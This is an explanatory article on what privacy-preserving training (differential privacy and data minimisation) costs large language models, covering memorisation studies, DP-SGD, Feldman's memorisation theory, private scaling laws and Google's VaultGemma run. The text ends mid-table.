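# The cost of privacy-preserving training to the capability and alignment of large models

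## What private training is and how its cost is measured

Privacy-preserving training is a set of methods for building machine-learning models that reveal little about any one person in their training data. It matters most for large language models, which learn to predict text from trillions of words, many of them from web pages that contain names, addresses and phone numbers. Developers mainly do this in two ways. They add random noise during training under a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy (DP), or they use less personal data in the first place, which is called data minimisation. Noise makes learning slower and less exact, and with data minimisation the model cannot learn from the data that developers leave out.

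The case for private training starts from memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested this with web passages that contained an email address or a phone number. It gave models the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the address or number, and counted a success only when the model continued with the exact string. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, completed 329 of 4,695 email addresses and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers. Meta has not confirmed that the passages were in its training data, and some of the hits could be guesses, since an address often follows from a name. But GPT-J 6B, an older model whose training data did include the collection the passages came from, completed 726 of the email addresses and 495 of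 the phone numbers. Paraphrasing the English lead-in also cut the number of email addresses recovered to roughly a quarter or a third of what it had been, a larger drop than we would expect if the models were guessing from context.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ordinary use with attacks in which the attacker already has the text that precedes a passage, using three models whose full training sets are public. When the prompts were natural sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were passages of 50 tokens or more that appeared verbatim in the training data. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, as in an attack, the figure was 14 to 52 in 10,000. With no prompt, or a single common word, the models copied about as much as under attack in three of four pairings of model and dataset, though most of the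 copied text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites measurements by Carlini and colleagues in which memorisation rose with the size of the model, the number of times a text occurred and the amount of context in the prompt. Most users will therefore rarely see a stranger's phone number, but someone who deliberately tries to extract one has a fair chance of succeeding.

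### The guarantee

Differential privacy turns "reveals little" into an inequality. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them has one extra record. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing the record can make no outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The factor e^ε is about 1.6 at ε = 0.5 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, while ε = ∞ means no privacy. The allowance δ has to be tiny, because an algorithm that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a practical survey, describes the usual choice of δ as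 smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The factor e^ε is easier to judge as a limit on how sure an attacker can be. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Anna's record was in the data, an attack called membership inference, and starts from even odds. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies those odds by the ratio of the model's probability with Anna's record to its probability without it, and differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε. Odds of 1 to 1 become at most e^ε to 1, a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Bernau, Eibl and colleagues (2021) proved in *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit 𝜖 in differentially private deep learning* that this bound holds over a whole sequence of training steps, and that when δ is above zero it holds with probability 1 − δ. With δ negligible, the attacker can be at most 62% sure at ε = 0.5, 88% sure at ε = 2 and 99.97% sure at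 ε = 8.

That last figure is awkward, because Ponomareva and colleagues give values below ten as a reasonable choice in practice, and call only those under one strong. The attacker in the proof is extraordinarily well informed, though. In the version that Bernau and colleagues analyse, he knows every other record in the dataset and watches each noisy update as training runs. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, concede that the worst-case guarantee is nearly vacuous at many settings in real use, while the best known attacks fail once anyone relaxes the assumptions even mildly. Their own bound covers any starting probability p and depends on nothing else except ε: the attacker's chance of success is at most e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p). Some values, again with δ negligible:

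| ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% | Starting from one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 0.3% |

Someone trying to guess a random six-digit code in another person's file starts with a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Even at ε = 8, differential privacy keeps that chance very small, but it gives little protection against an attacker who starts with a 1% chance. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) makes a related argument: real attackers usually know what population the data came from but don't know any of its records for certain, so a guarantee weaker than the worst-case one is enough to stop them. Such arguments are more useful than a list of failed attacks, because a better attack could still be found.

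### One step of DP-SGD

The standard private training algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is a list of numbers giving how the model's error on that example changes with each parameter. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite the average gradient. DP-SGD changes this procedure in two places.

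In a simple example, a model has two parameters, the batch has three examples, the maximum gradient length is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Example B | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| Example C | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Sum | (3.6, 2) | | (1.2, −0.2) |

1. Clip. The algorithm shrinks any gradient longer than 1 to length 1 and keeps its direction. A and C shrink; B stays as it is.
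2. Sum. The clipped gradients add up to (1.2, −0.2). The second number has changed sign, because A's large gradient no longer outweighs C's.
3. Add noise. The algorithm draws one random number per parameter, say −0.5 and 0.9, and the sum becomes (0.7, 0.7).
4. Average. Dividing by three gives about (0.23, 0.23).
5. Update. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.1, both parameters go down by 0.023. Without privacy they would have gone down by 0.12 and 0.067.

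Adding or removing one example changes the clipped sum by a length of at most 1, and the guarantee comes from adding noise of that size, which makes the change hard to detect. Each step still reveals a little, so developers use software to add up the privacy loss over all the steps. The total is lower because each step uses only a random sample of the data. After training, nothing done with the model adds to the privacy loss unless someone goes back to the private data. All this describes the algorithm on paper. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists "privacy hazards", which are pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

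In the toy example, the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the number of examples in the batch, is one third. The noise is therefore about as large as the signal, which makes learning hard. With 3,000 examples and the same noise, the average clipped gradient would be about the same size but its noise would be a thousand times smaller, which is why private training uses very large batches. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats the noise-batch ratio as a better guide to how well a model will learn than the raw amount of noise, and its experiments cover ratios from 1/64 down to about one in eight million. Larger batches do not fix the distortion from clipping, which in the example reversed the sign of the second number before any noise was added.

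### What counts as one record

The definition protects "a record", and developers have to decide what counts as one. Their choice is called the privacy unit. For *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model that Google pretrained with DP, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and two copies of the same sequence count as two units. In work on preference data, the unit can be a single label, such as that somebody preferred answer A to answer B. Under user-level privacy, the unit is all the data from one account.

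Suppose three developers all report ε = 2 but protect different units: a sequence, a preference label and a user. If the unit is a sequence, an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 88% sure that a particular sequence was in the data. If a woman wrote four of those sequences, the guarantee for all four together weakens to about ε = 8, and the attacker can become up to 99.97% sure that she is in the data. If the unit is a preference label, the 88% limit applies to which answer she chose, and the guarantee doesn't limit what the model might reveal about the question she asked. The 88% limit covers her whole contribution, regardless of its size, only if the unit is a user.

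The second of these sums relies on group privacy, which Ponomareva and colleagues use to show that the guarantee degrades gradually. For example, somebody with two accounts in a system that protects accounts at ε = 1 has an effective ε of about 2. They warn that converting from small units to large ones can give a loose bound and that there is no obvious way to convert back. Even user-level privacy has limits, because one person may have several accounts and one fact may appear in several users' contributions. If five members of a family each write about one member's illness, the illness appears in five units.

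Values of ε are directly comparable only if they rest on the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Some papers define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a record, as above, and others by replacing one. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is about twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement definition.

### Using less data

Data minimisation is a legal requirement under Article 5(1)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR, which says personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes this rule in its guidance and advises organisations to work out the minimum the purpose needs and hold no more. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024), the European Union's data protection board, told national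 regulators to look at how much personal data a developer processes and whether the amount is proportionate to the interest the developer is pursuing. For a language model, data minimisation can mean honouring opt-outs, leaving out whole sources or filtering out personal details.

None of this comes with a number like ε. Removing a document guarantees that the model cannot memorise that copy of it, but does not limit what the model reveals about the people still in the data. Nor does it help someone whose phone number also appears on a page that the filter missed. European law does have a standard for the finished model. In a webinar, the EDPB (2025) explained that a model can count as anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to train it, directly or through queries, and it listed minimisation among the measures a developer can point to. Regulators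 judge case by case whether extraction is "very unlikely".

The two approaches also conflict. DP training needs data from a great many people, so that each person's contribution is hard to detect, and the developer still collects and processes all of that data. Data minimisation reduces what the developer collects, but the developer then trains the model in the normal way, so it can memorise what remains. The two can be combined, but the noise does more harm to the model when the dataset is smaller.

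### Where in training the privacy applies

Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or a missing one, across a huge body of general text, and acquires most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, a developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as summarising medical notes. Preference training teaches the model to behave as people want, including when to refuse, using records of which of two answers a person preferred. Each stage has its own data and can have its own privacy guarantee. Most private training so far happens at the fine-tuning stage because it takes less compute, but Google's *VaultGemma* paper argues that this protects only the fine-tuning data and leaves in place whatever the model memorised in pretraining. Preference data can reveal more than which answer a person liked.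 *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) found that, with the large chatbot providers, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down could hand over the entire conversation for training, even if the user had opted out, and that Anthropic could keep such conversations for up to ten years.

For chatbots, "privacy" can also mean contextual privacy, which Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) describe in *Privacy Collapse* as the ability to reason about when sharing something is appropriate in a given social setting. An assistant that lacks this ability and has access to someone's email might mention her diagnosis in a message to her landlord. Adding noise during training would not prevent this leak, because the information came from the assistant's current context and was never in its training data. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models on ordinary conversations about emotional situations that contained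 no privacy violations, and the models' accuracy on a test of contextual privacy fell by 20% to 24% relative to its starting level. Fine-tuning on school mathematics did no measurable harm. A model that handles contextual privacy well could still recite a stranger's phone number from its pretraining data.

Mireshghallah and Li count five kinds of privacy incident with language models: leaks of training data, leaks of chat logs through the provider, leaks through agents that act for a user, inference of things like age or location from innocent-looking text, and the piecing together of scattered public facts. They think researchers have given memorisation far too much attention, and they may be right where the concern is what a person should type into a chatbot. The costs of DP and data minimisation are a narrower question, and a model's good score for discretion doesn't show whether those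 costs are high or low.

### What it costs, and how to tell

The most visible effect of private training is a loss of capability. Researchers usually express this loss as a utility gap, the difference in prediction error on held-out text or in scores on standard tests between a privately trained model and a comparable one trained without privacy.

Private training also takes more compute. DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example, which most training software does not readily provide, and Ponomareva and colleagues identify clipping those gradients as the slowest part of the algorithm. The larger batches and the extra runs to find good settings add to the compute. Private training also needs more data. Ponomareva and colleagues say that private fine-tuning of a language model typically requires at least tens of thousands of privacy units, which is feasible when each unit is an app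 user but not when each unit is a hospital.

Researchers have measured private training's effects on behaviour less than its other effects. A privately trained model might lose accuracy on rare facts, become overconfident, refuse the wrong requests, serve some groups of people worse than others, or give way more easily to hostile inputs. An average test score can hide any of these changes. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that in models that lost a fifth of their accuracy on discretion, scores on a standard safety test moved by at most 2%.

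A developer can often trade one drawback of private training for another, for example by using more compute for larger batches to lose less utility. But McKenna and colleagues found that extra compute sometimes brought little or no improvement unless the dataset or the privacy budget grew as well. A utility gap is therefore hard to interpret without the ε, the privacy unit, the amount of data and the compute behind it.

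Researchers can attribute a gap between a private and a non-private model to privacy only if both models have the same architecture, starting point, training data and tuning effort, and take the same tests. McKenna and colleagues included runs with the noise set to zero, which isolates the effect of noise. But they clipped gradients in every run, so a gap against that baseline leaves out any loss caused by clipping. For data minimisation, the natural comparison is between a model trained on the full dataset and one trained on a reduced dataset. Without a third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random, researchers can't tell whether the loss came from having less personal data or just less data.

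Many published comparisons fall short of this, often because the baseline is overfitted. A model that makes many passes over a small dataset begins to learn its quirks and does worse on new text. Clipping and noise limit this overfitting in the private model, so it can match or even beat the baseline, and privacy then appears not to reduce performance. Stopping the baseline's training at its best score on held-out data would have avoided this problem.

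Sometimes the base model can already do the task. Suppose it scores 90% before any fine-tuning, 92% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% after private fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning scores only one point lower than ordinary fine-tuning, but that point is half of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on the private data. Readers can't work this out unless the paper also reports the base model's score.

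Unequal tuning effort is the hardest flaw to spot from outside. The best settings under DP are very different from the best settings without it, so equal effort does not mean identical settings. McKenna and colleagues found that the split of compute between model size, batch size and training steps that works best without privacy is far from the best with it, even at very large ε, and that choosing the split well reduced the compute needed for comparable results by a factor of 5 to 100. A researcher who reuses the ordinary recipe for the private model will therefore overstate the cost of privacy, possibly by a lot, while one who spends weeks tuning the private model and compares it with an off-the-shelf baseline will understate it. Few readers can tell which happened unless a paper reports how many settings were tried for each model.

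## What theory predicts about the cost

Better tuning can narrow the gap between a private model and an ordinary one, but even the best tuning may not close it. Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when much of the data consists of rare cases, a learner can get close to the best possible accuracy only by memorising individual examples. Differential privacy limits the effect of any one example on the model, so it also limits this memorisation.

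### Why rare cases call for memorisation

Feldman defines memorisation in terms of a training example's label, which is the right answer attached to it. He takes the probability that a model trained with the example gives that answer, and subtracts the probability for a model trained without it. If the difference is large, say above 0.5, the model has memorised the label. This is a narrower meaning of memorisation than reciting a passage.

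Suppose a developer wants a model that can give the year the railway reached a place. There are 100 possible years, all equally likely, and knowing the year for one place doesn't help predict it for another. Half of the questions people ask are about 500 towns, and the other half are about 500,000 hamlets. The training set consists of 1,000 of these questions, drawn at random, with their answers.

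| | Towns | Hamlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of places | 500 | 500,000 |
| Share of questions about each place | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Places that appear exactly once in training (expected) | 184 | 500 |
| Accuracy gained by memorising all of those | 18.2 points | 0.05 points |

Memorising the 184 towns would help the learner a lot with new questions, while memorising the 500 hamlets would hardly help. But the learner has no advance information about which places are popular, and each of these 684 has appeared exactly once, so it cannot distinguish the towns from the hamlets. If it memorises everything, it will answer about 32% of new questions correctly. If it memorises only places it has seen at least twice, it will lose 18 points and answer 14% correctly. (The mixture of frequencies comes from an example of Feldman's.) Errors in the data cause the same problem, because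 a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable during training from a useful example of something rare, as *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out.

The general theorem has a simple form:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong).

Here τ is the average share of future cases that resemble an example seen once. In the railway case it is (184 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.000001)/684, or about 0.00027. Feldman also calculated the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind of case has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 kinds of case and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy on a task with ten possible answers, where the best possible error is about 15%. The added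 error is nearly zero if no kind of case has a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of examples, because almost every kind seen once is then too rare to affect accuracy much.

Without the record for a given place, the model can only guess the year, with some probability p of being right. By the definition of differential privacy, adding the record can raise that probability to at most e^ε·p + δ, whichever private algorithm is used. With 100 possible years p is 1%, so at ε = 2 the model can give the right year for a place it has seen once at most 7.4% of the time. Nearly the same calculation applies to an attacker guessing a secret in somebody's file, because the guarantee covers a rare fact in the same way as a secret. Feldman proved the bound even for a much weaker guarantee, which protects only the label and covers only a single prediction.

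### Repetition

Group privacy weakens the guarantee for somebody who wrote several records, and it also lets a private model learn facts that many records share. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which ε becomes kε and δ becomes k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ for k records. The table applies this formula to *VaultGemma*'s privacy budget of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its last two columns give the highest probability that a model could learn a fact from k records, first for a year with 100 possible values and then for a random six-digit code.

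| Records with the fact | kε | Allowance δ | Limit for the year | Limit for the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 55% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | over 99% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | over 99% | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00013 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 12 | 24 | above 1 | none | none |

The limit gets close to 100% at about k = ln(1/p)/ε, so halving ε doubles the number of records a model needs before it can recall a fact with near certainty. In the railway example, the limits for places seen once and twice together hold accuracy to at most 11%, compared with 32% without privacy. The guarantee imposes no limit on facts that appear in thousands of sequences, such as the capital of France. But the noise may still prevent the model from learning them, so the number of records needed in practice could be much higher than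 the formula gives, and experiments have to measure it.

The same arithmetic weakens the protection of repeated text. Google's sampling could put one document into VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times. Each copy counts as its own privacy unit, so for a sequence that appears seven times the formula gives ε = 14. At that value, the theorem no longer rules out learning even a random six-digit code, though only experiments can show whether anyone can extract such text from the model. The guarantee weakens just as much for a fact that seven people each report in their own words.

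These are worst-case figures. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), which measures privacy by the error rates of the best possible attacker, proves that its version of the group bound is the best available for private algorithms in general. For DP-SGD, *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (2022) found that privacy loss on the 2019 paper's scale can grow with roughly the square root of the number of copies, so seven copies weaken protection by a factor of about 2.6. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) also calls conversions that start only from the per-record guarantee "generally loose". If so, repeated text is safer than the table suggests, and a private model also needs more repetitions to learn a fact.

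### How much noise DP-SGD needs

Feldman's limit applies to every differentially private algorithm. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derive a further limit specific to DP-SGD from the minimum noise it needs. They again assume the worst-case attacker, who sees every noisy update and knows exactly what everyone except the target contributed to it. After subtracting those contributions, the attacker is left with either noise alone or noise plus the target's gradient.

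The theorem covers one pass over the data, shuffled and cut into M batches, so the target's record falls into exactly one of them. Let the maximum gradient length be 1 and the standard deviation of the noise be σ. After dividing by σ, the attacker has M random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and if the target was in the data, one of the numbers is higher by 1/σ. He simply looks at the largest. Without the target, the largest of M such numbers is rarely above √(2 ln M), which is about 3.5 for 390 batches. If 1/σ is at least that big, he can set his threshold at 1/σ. He will then catch the target at least half the time and raise a false alarm at most 12% of the time. In general, either

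σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8)·(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)),

where κ measures how far the attacker's error rates are from those of random guessing. With 390 batches and noise below the floor, an attacker who starts from even odds is right at least 72% of the time. Ertan and van Dijk prove a somewhat weaker version for Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently. They also note that most implementations shuffle the data but compute ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, which can make the privacy look better than it is.

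The floor falls very slowly as the number of batches grows. With batches of 256 it is 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, and still 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images with captions. Noise at the floor doesn't buy much privacy either. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, with batches of 128, it gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. Even so, it did a lot of damage to accuracy. These are the results for an image classifier after 25 passes with shuffling:

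| Batch size | Noise σ | Noise-batch ratio | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with clipping and noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.29 | 0.0023 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.0006 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

From the first row to the last, the loss from private training falls from 39 points to 6 even though the noise increases, because the noise-batch ratio falls by a factor of about 20. (The ordinary model also gets much worse, since larger batches mean fewer updates.) These losses probably overstate how much privacy hurts performance, because Ertan and van Dijk used optimiser settings chosen for training without noise and tuned only the clipping length under noise. A text classifier in the same paper reached 75% after one pass, 54% after ten and 83% after 25, which looks more like the result of poor settings than a general property of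 private learning.

Google trained VaultGemma with σ = 0.614, about three times the floor for a run of that size, and reported ε ≤ 2. It could use this much noise because each batch held about 518,000 sequences, which lowers the noise-batch ratio to roughly one in a million. The theorem sets a minimum for σ but not for this ratio. A developer with enough data and compute can therefore exceed the floor easily, but one with 50,000 records cannot fill such batches.

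### Do the limits bind on real data?

Real attackers know far less than the one in the proof, and Ertan and van Dijk say their result reflects the assumptions about the attacker more than the algorithm. But a developer who wants to report ε = 2 still has to add the noise that the worst case requires, whoever the real attackers are. A more realistic view of attackers lets the developer add less noise only if it persuades them to accept a larger ε. A larger ε greatly loosens Feldman's limit. At ε = 8, the limit no longer prevents a model from learning a fact from a single record if that fact has fewer than about 3,000 equally likely answers.

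Feldman's theorem also depends on assumptions about the data. It concerns classification and assumes that the rest of the data gives little help with a rare case, and that learning one example improves the model's answers on others of the same kind. Text often breaks the first assumption, since a person's name may hint at a nationality and a job title at a degree. The theory has decent support on images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) removed memorised examples from standard image datasets and found that accuracy dropped significantly. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual training and test images in which the model's success on the test image depended on memorising the training image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization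 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts that work as support but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

More data should help, with a catch. Feldman calculated the loss for a task with ten possible answers and an ε of about 1.8:

| Kinds of case | Training examples | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.5 points |
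| 25,000 | 50,000 | 3.1 points |

Five times as much data about the same subjects cuts the loss by more than half. If the extra data brings in new rare subjects at the same rate, as a bigger crawl of the web might, the loss hardly changes. The first two rows can also describe two groups in one dataset, with 10,000 and 50,000 examples. The smaller group then loses more than twice as much. Noise adds to the disparity because it is larger relative to a smaller group. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) shows this for simple statistics.

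Public pretraining could avoid much of the performance loss from private training, because the limit on what a model can learn from one private record depends on how likely the model already was to give the right answer. At ε = 0.5, one record can raise a 1% chance of the right answer to only 1.6%. If a base model already gives the right answer 60% of the time, private fine-tuning has less to add, and one record could raise the figure to at most 76%. (The privacy guarantee also covers wrong answers, so their 40% share can shrink only by a factor of e^ε, to 24%.) But the pretraining data stays unprotected, and public pretraining doesn't help with facts that exist only in the private records, such as a patient's reaction to a drug. Learning those facts may be the reason for fine-tuning.

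If these arguments hold for large language models, a private model should do nearly as well as an ordinary one on grammar and on facts that appear in thousands of records, and lose most on facts that appear in only a few. It should need more records to learn a fact as ε gets smaller. Small groups should lose more accuracy than large ones, and the gap should narrow as developers add data on the same subjects. Private fine-tuning should reduce accuracy least where the base model could already answer correctly. A loss spread evenly over common and rare facts would count against the long-tail explanation. It would suggest instead that the batches were too small or the clipping too severe, both of which a developer can adjust.

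## Pretraining with differential privacy: scaling experiments and VaultGemma

Larger batches reduce the harm from noise, but they take compute that a developer could use for a bigger model or a longer run. The trade-off is hardest in pretraining, where the model starts from random weights and has learned nothing from public data. McKenna and colleagues at Google found by experiment how best to divide compute among batch size, model size and training length. Google then used a refined version of their method to plan VaultGemma, which at its release in September 2025 was the largest open language model pretrained with DP.

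### How the scaling experiments worked

A scaling law predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it, which in ordinary training are the number of parameters and the amount of text. In private training, the error also depends on ε and the number of people in the data, and it depends much more on batch size, so there are too many combinations to test them all. McKenna and colleagues assumed that these three factors affect learning mainly through the noise-batch ratio, so they had to vary only that ratio, the size of the model and the number of training steps.

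The experiments used BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words. The models had between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters, and each trained on batches of 1,024 text sequences for up to 128,000 steps, at 18 levels of noise and also without noise. The team measured error as cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives the right word a high probability. A model that always narrowed the choice to ten equally likely words would have an error of 2.3, and one that narrowed it to a hundred would have an error of 4.6. On logarithmic scales, error rises with noise slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. A simple formula with one extra term for noise predicted the noisiest runs badly, so the team interpolated between its measurements instead.

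With the fitted function, a developer can plan a private run as follows:

1. Fix the compute budget C, the privacy budget ε and the number of people N.
2. List the combinations of model size M, batch size B and number of steps T that use exactly that much compute. For sequences of S tokens, the usual estimate is C = 6·M·B·S·T floating-point operations (FLOPs).
3. For each combination, use privacy accounting software to find the least noise that achieves ε, and divide it by B to get the noise-batch ratio.
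4. Look up the predicted error for each combination and choose the lowest.

None of these steps involves training a model, so comparing thousands of plans is cheap.

The central assumption is only roughly true. McKenna and colleagues trained a very small model with several real batch sizes at a noise-batch ratio of about 1 in 33,000. Under the assumption, the error should have been about the same for each batch size, but it was 3.59 for batches of 128 and 4.06 for batches of 8,192. The team ruled out several explanations, including badly chosen learning rates and a bug in the training software, but never found the cause. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 did give nearly the same error, which offers some reassurance about extrapolating to the much larger batches that private training needs.

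A bigger worry is that many of the recommended plans make a hundred or more passes over the data, while no model in the experiments finished one. For 100 million people at ε = 1, the recommended run has 58,000 steps with batches of 220,000, or about 128 sequences per person. The prediction is sound if each person can supply 128 different sequences, which is the case McKenna and colleagues say their results fit best. If each person contributed only one sequence, the model would see it about 128 times and would probably do worse than predicted.

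### Smaller models and far more text

With 10²² FLOPs, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, roughly a hundredth of the 10¹⁰ that an ordinary scaling law would predict. When McKenna and colleagues set the noise to zero, their experiments reproduced the ordinary pattern, in which the best model size and the amount of training text grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases. The smaller optimal size therefore seems to come from the noise rather than from something particular to BERT or the team's training setup.

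A likely reason is that DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter's gradient, while clipping limits the length of the whole gradient. At the same noise-batch ratio, a model with 100 times as many parameters has a noise vector ten times as long, but the limit on the gradient's length stays the same. Extra compute therefore reduces the noise if it is used for larger batches, but increases it if it is used for more parameters.

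Private models also need far more text for their size. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 100 million parameters would train on 2 billion tokens. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a good ratio is 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter for ε between 1 and 10. At 50,000, the same model would train on 5 trillion tokens, though many would be repeats if the dataset were small.

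Loosening the privacy guarantee does surprisingly little to restore the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio behaved more like the one at ε = 1 than like that of ordinary training. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs and data from 10 million people, a near-standard training plan (335 million parameters and batches of 1,295) gave very poor results at most privacy budgets.

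Independent evidence on batch size comes from a different kind of model. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT model with 30 million parameters at ε = 8. The best batch size rose from 32–64 without privacy to 1,024–4,096 with it. They also compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. Without privacy, a recent optimiser called Muon did best at every batch size. With privacy, Muon did best only at small batch sizes, and the older Adam did best near the optimal batch size. The model is small, but the result suggests that improvements in ordinary training may not carry over to private training.

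### When more compute stops helping

Ordinary models keep improving as developers use more compute, but private models eventually stop improving unless the dataset or ε grows too. With the number of steps fixed, doubling the batch size at first nearly halves the noise-batch ratio. But larger batches also include each person's data more often, which reveals more about them, so developers must add more noise to keep ε the same. Eventually the noise has to double every time the batch size does, and the ratio stops falling.

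The formula that Gaponov and colleagues give for the noise on the average gradient makes the limit explicit. Up to a constant, the noise must be at least

√(T·ln(1/δ)) / (N·ε).

Only data from more people, a larger ε or fewer training steps can lower this floor, which does not depend on batch size. With fewer steps, the model also learns less.

McKenna and colleagues estimated where the gains run out for a range of datasets and budgets. Some of their results:

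| People | ε | Compute at which gains stop (FLOPs) | Best model size | Tokens per parameter | Predicted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 2,300 | 5.89 |
| 1 million | 16 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 19,000 | 3.61 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 23,000 | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 70 million | 67,000 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 49,000 | 2.26 |
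| 100 million | 16 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 150,000 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 130,000 | 1.36 |

Training on data from ten times as many people reduces error about as much as raising ε sixteenfold. For example, the error is 3.61 with a million people at ε = 16 and 3.73 with ten million at ε = 1. Since ε = 16 offers very weak protection in the worst case, a developer with a small dataset has no good way to recover the lost performance. A hospital group with a million patients could not pretrain a useful private language model on their records alone, however much it spent on computers.

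The compute figures are less certain than the errors. For 100 million people at ε = 1, the paper's main text gives a turning point of around 10²⁰ FLOPs, about one-fiftieth of the figure in the table. The curve flattens gradually, so the turning point depends on how small an improvement a developer still cares about.

A plan that minimises error for a given ε can also leave people less well protected than another plan with the same ε. At ε = 8, McKenna and colleagues varied the batch size and adjusted the noise to keep the (ε, δ) guarantee the same. Some batch sizes gave nearly the same error but very different limits on how well membership inference could succeed, because a single pair of ε and δ is only one point on the curve of guarantees that an algorithm satisfies. The researchers advise developers to check vulnerability to membership inference separately when tuning.

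### VaultGemma's training run

VaultGemma has a billion parameters and predicts the next token, as chatbots do. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and science articles as Gemma 2 27B, a much larger non-private model. Before the main run, Google fitted new scaling laws, using seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise. The final training error came within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that developers can plan private runs well beyond the scale of their test runs. However, the run tested Google's refitted laws, not the BERT figures above.

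The published settings are an average batch of 517,989 sequences, 1,024 tokens per sequence, 100,000 steps and noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.614. Several other quantities follow by calculation:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
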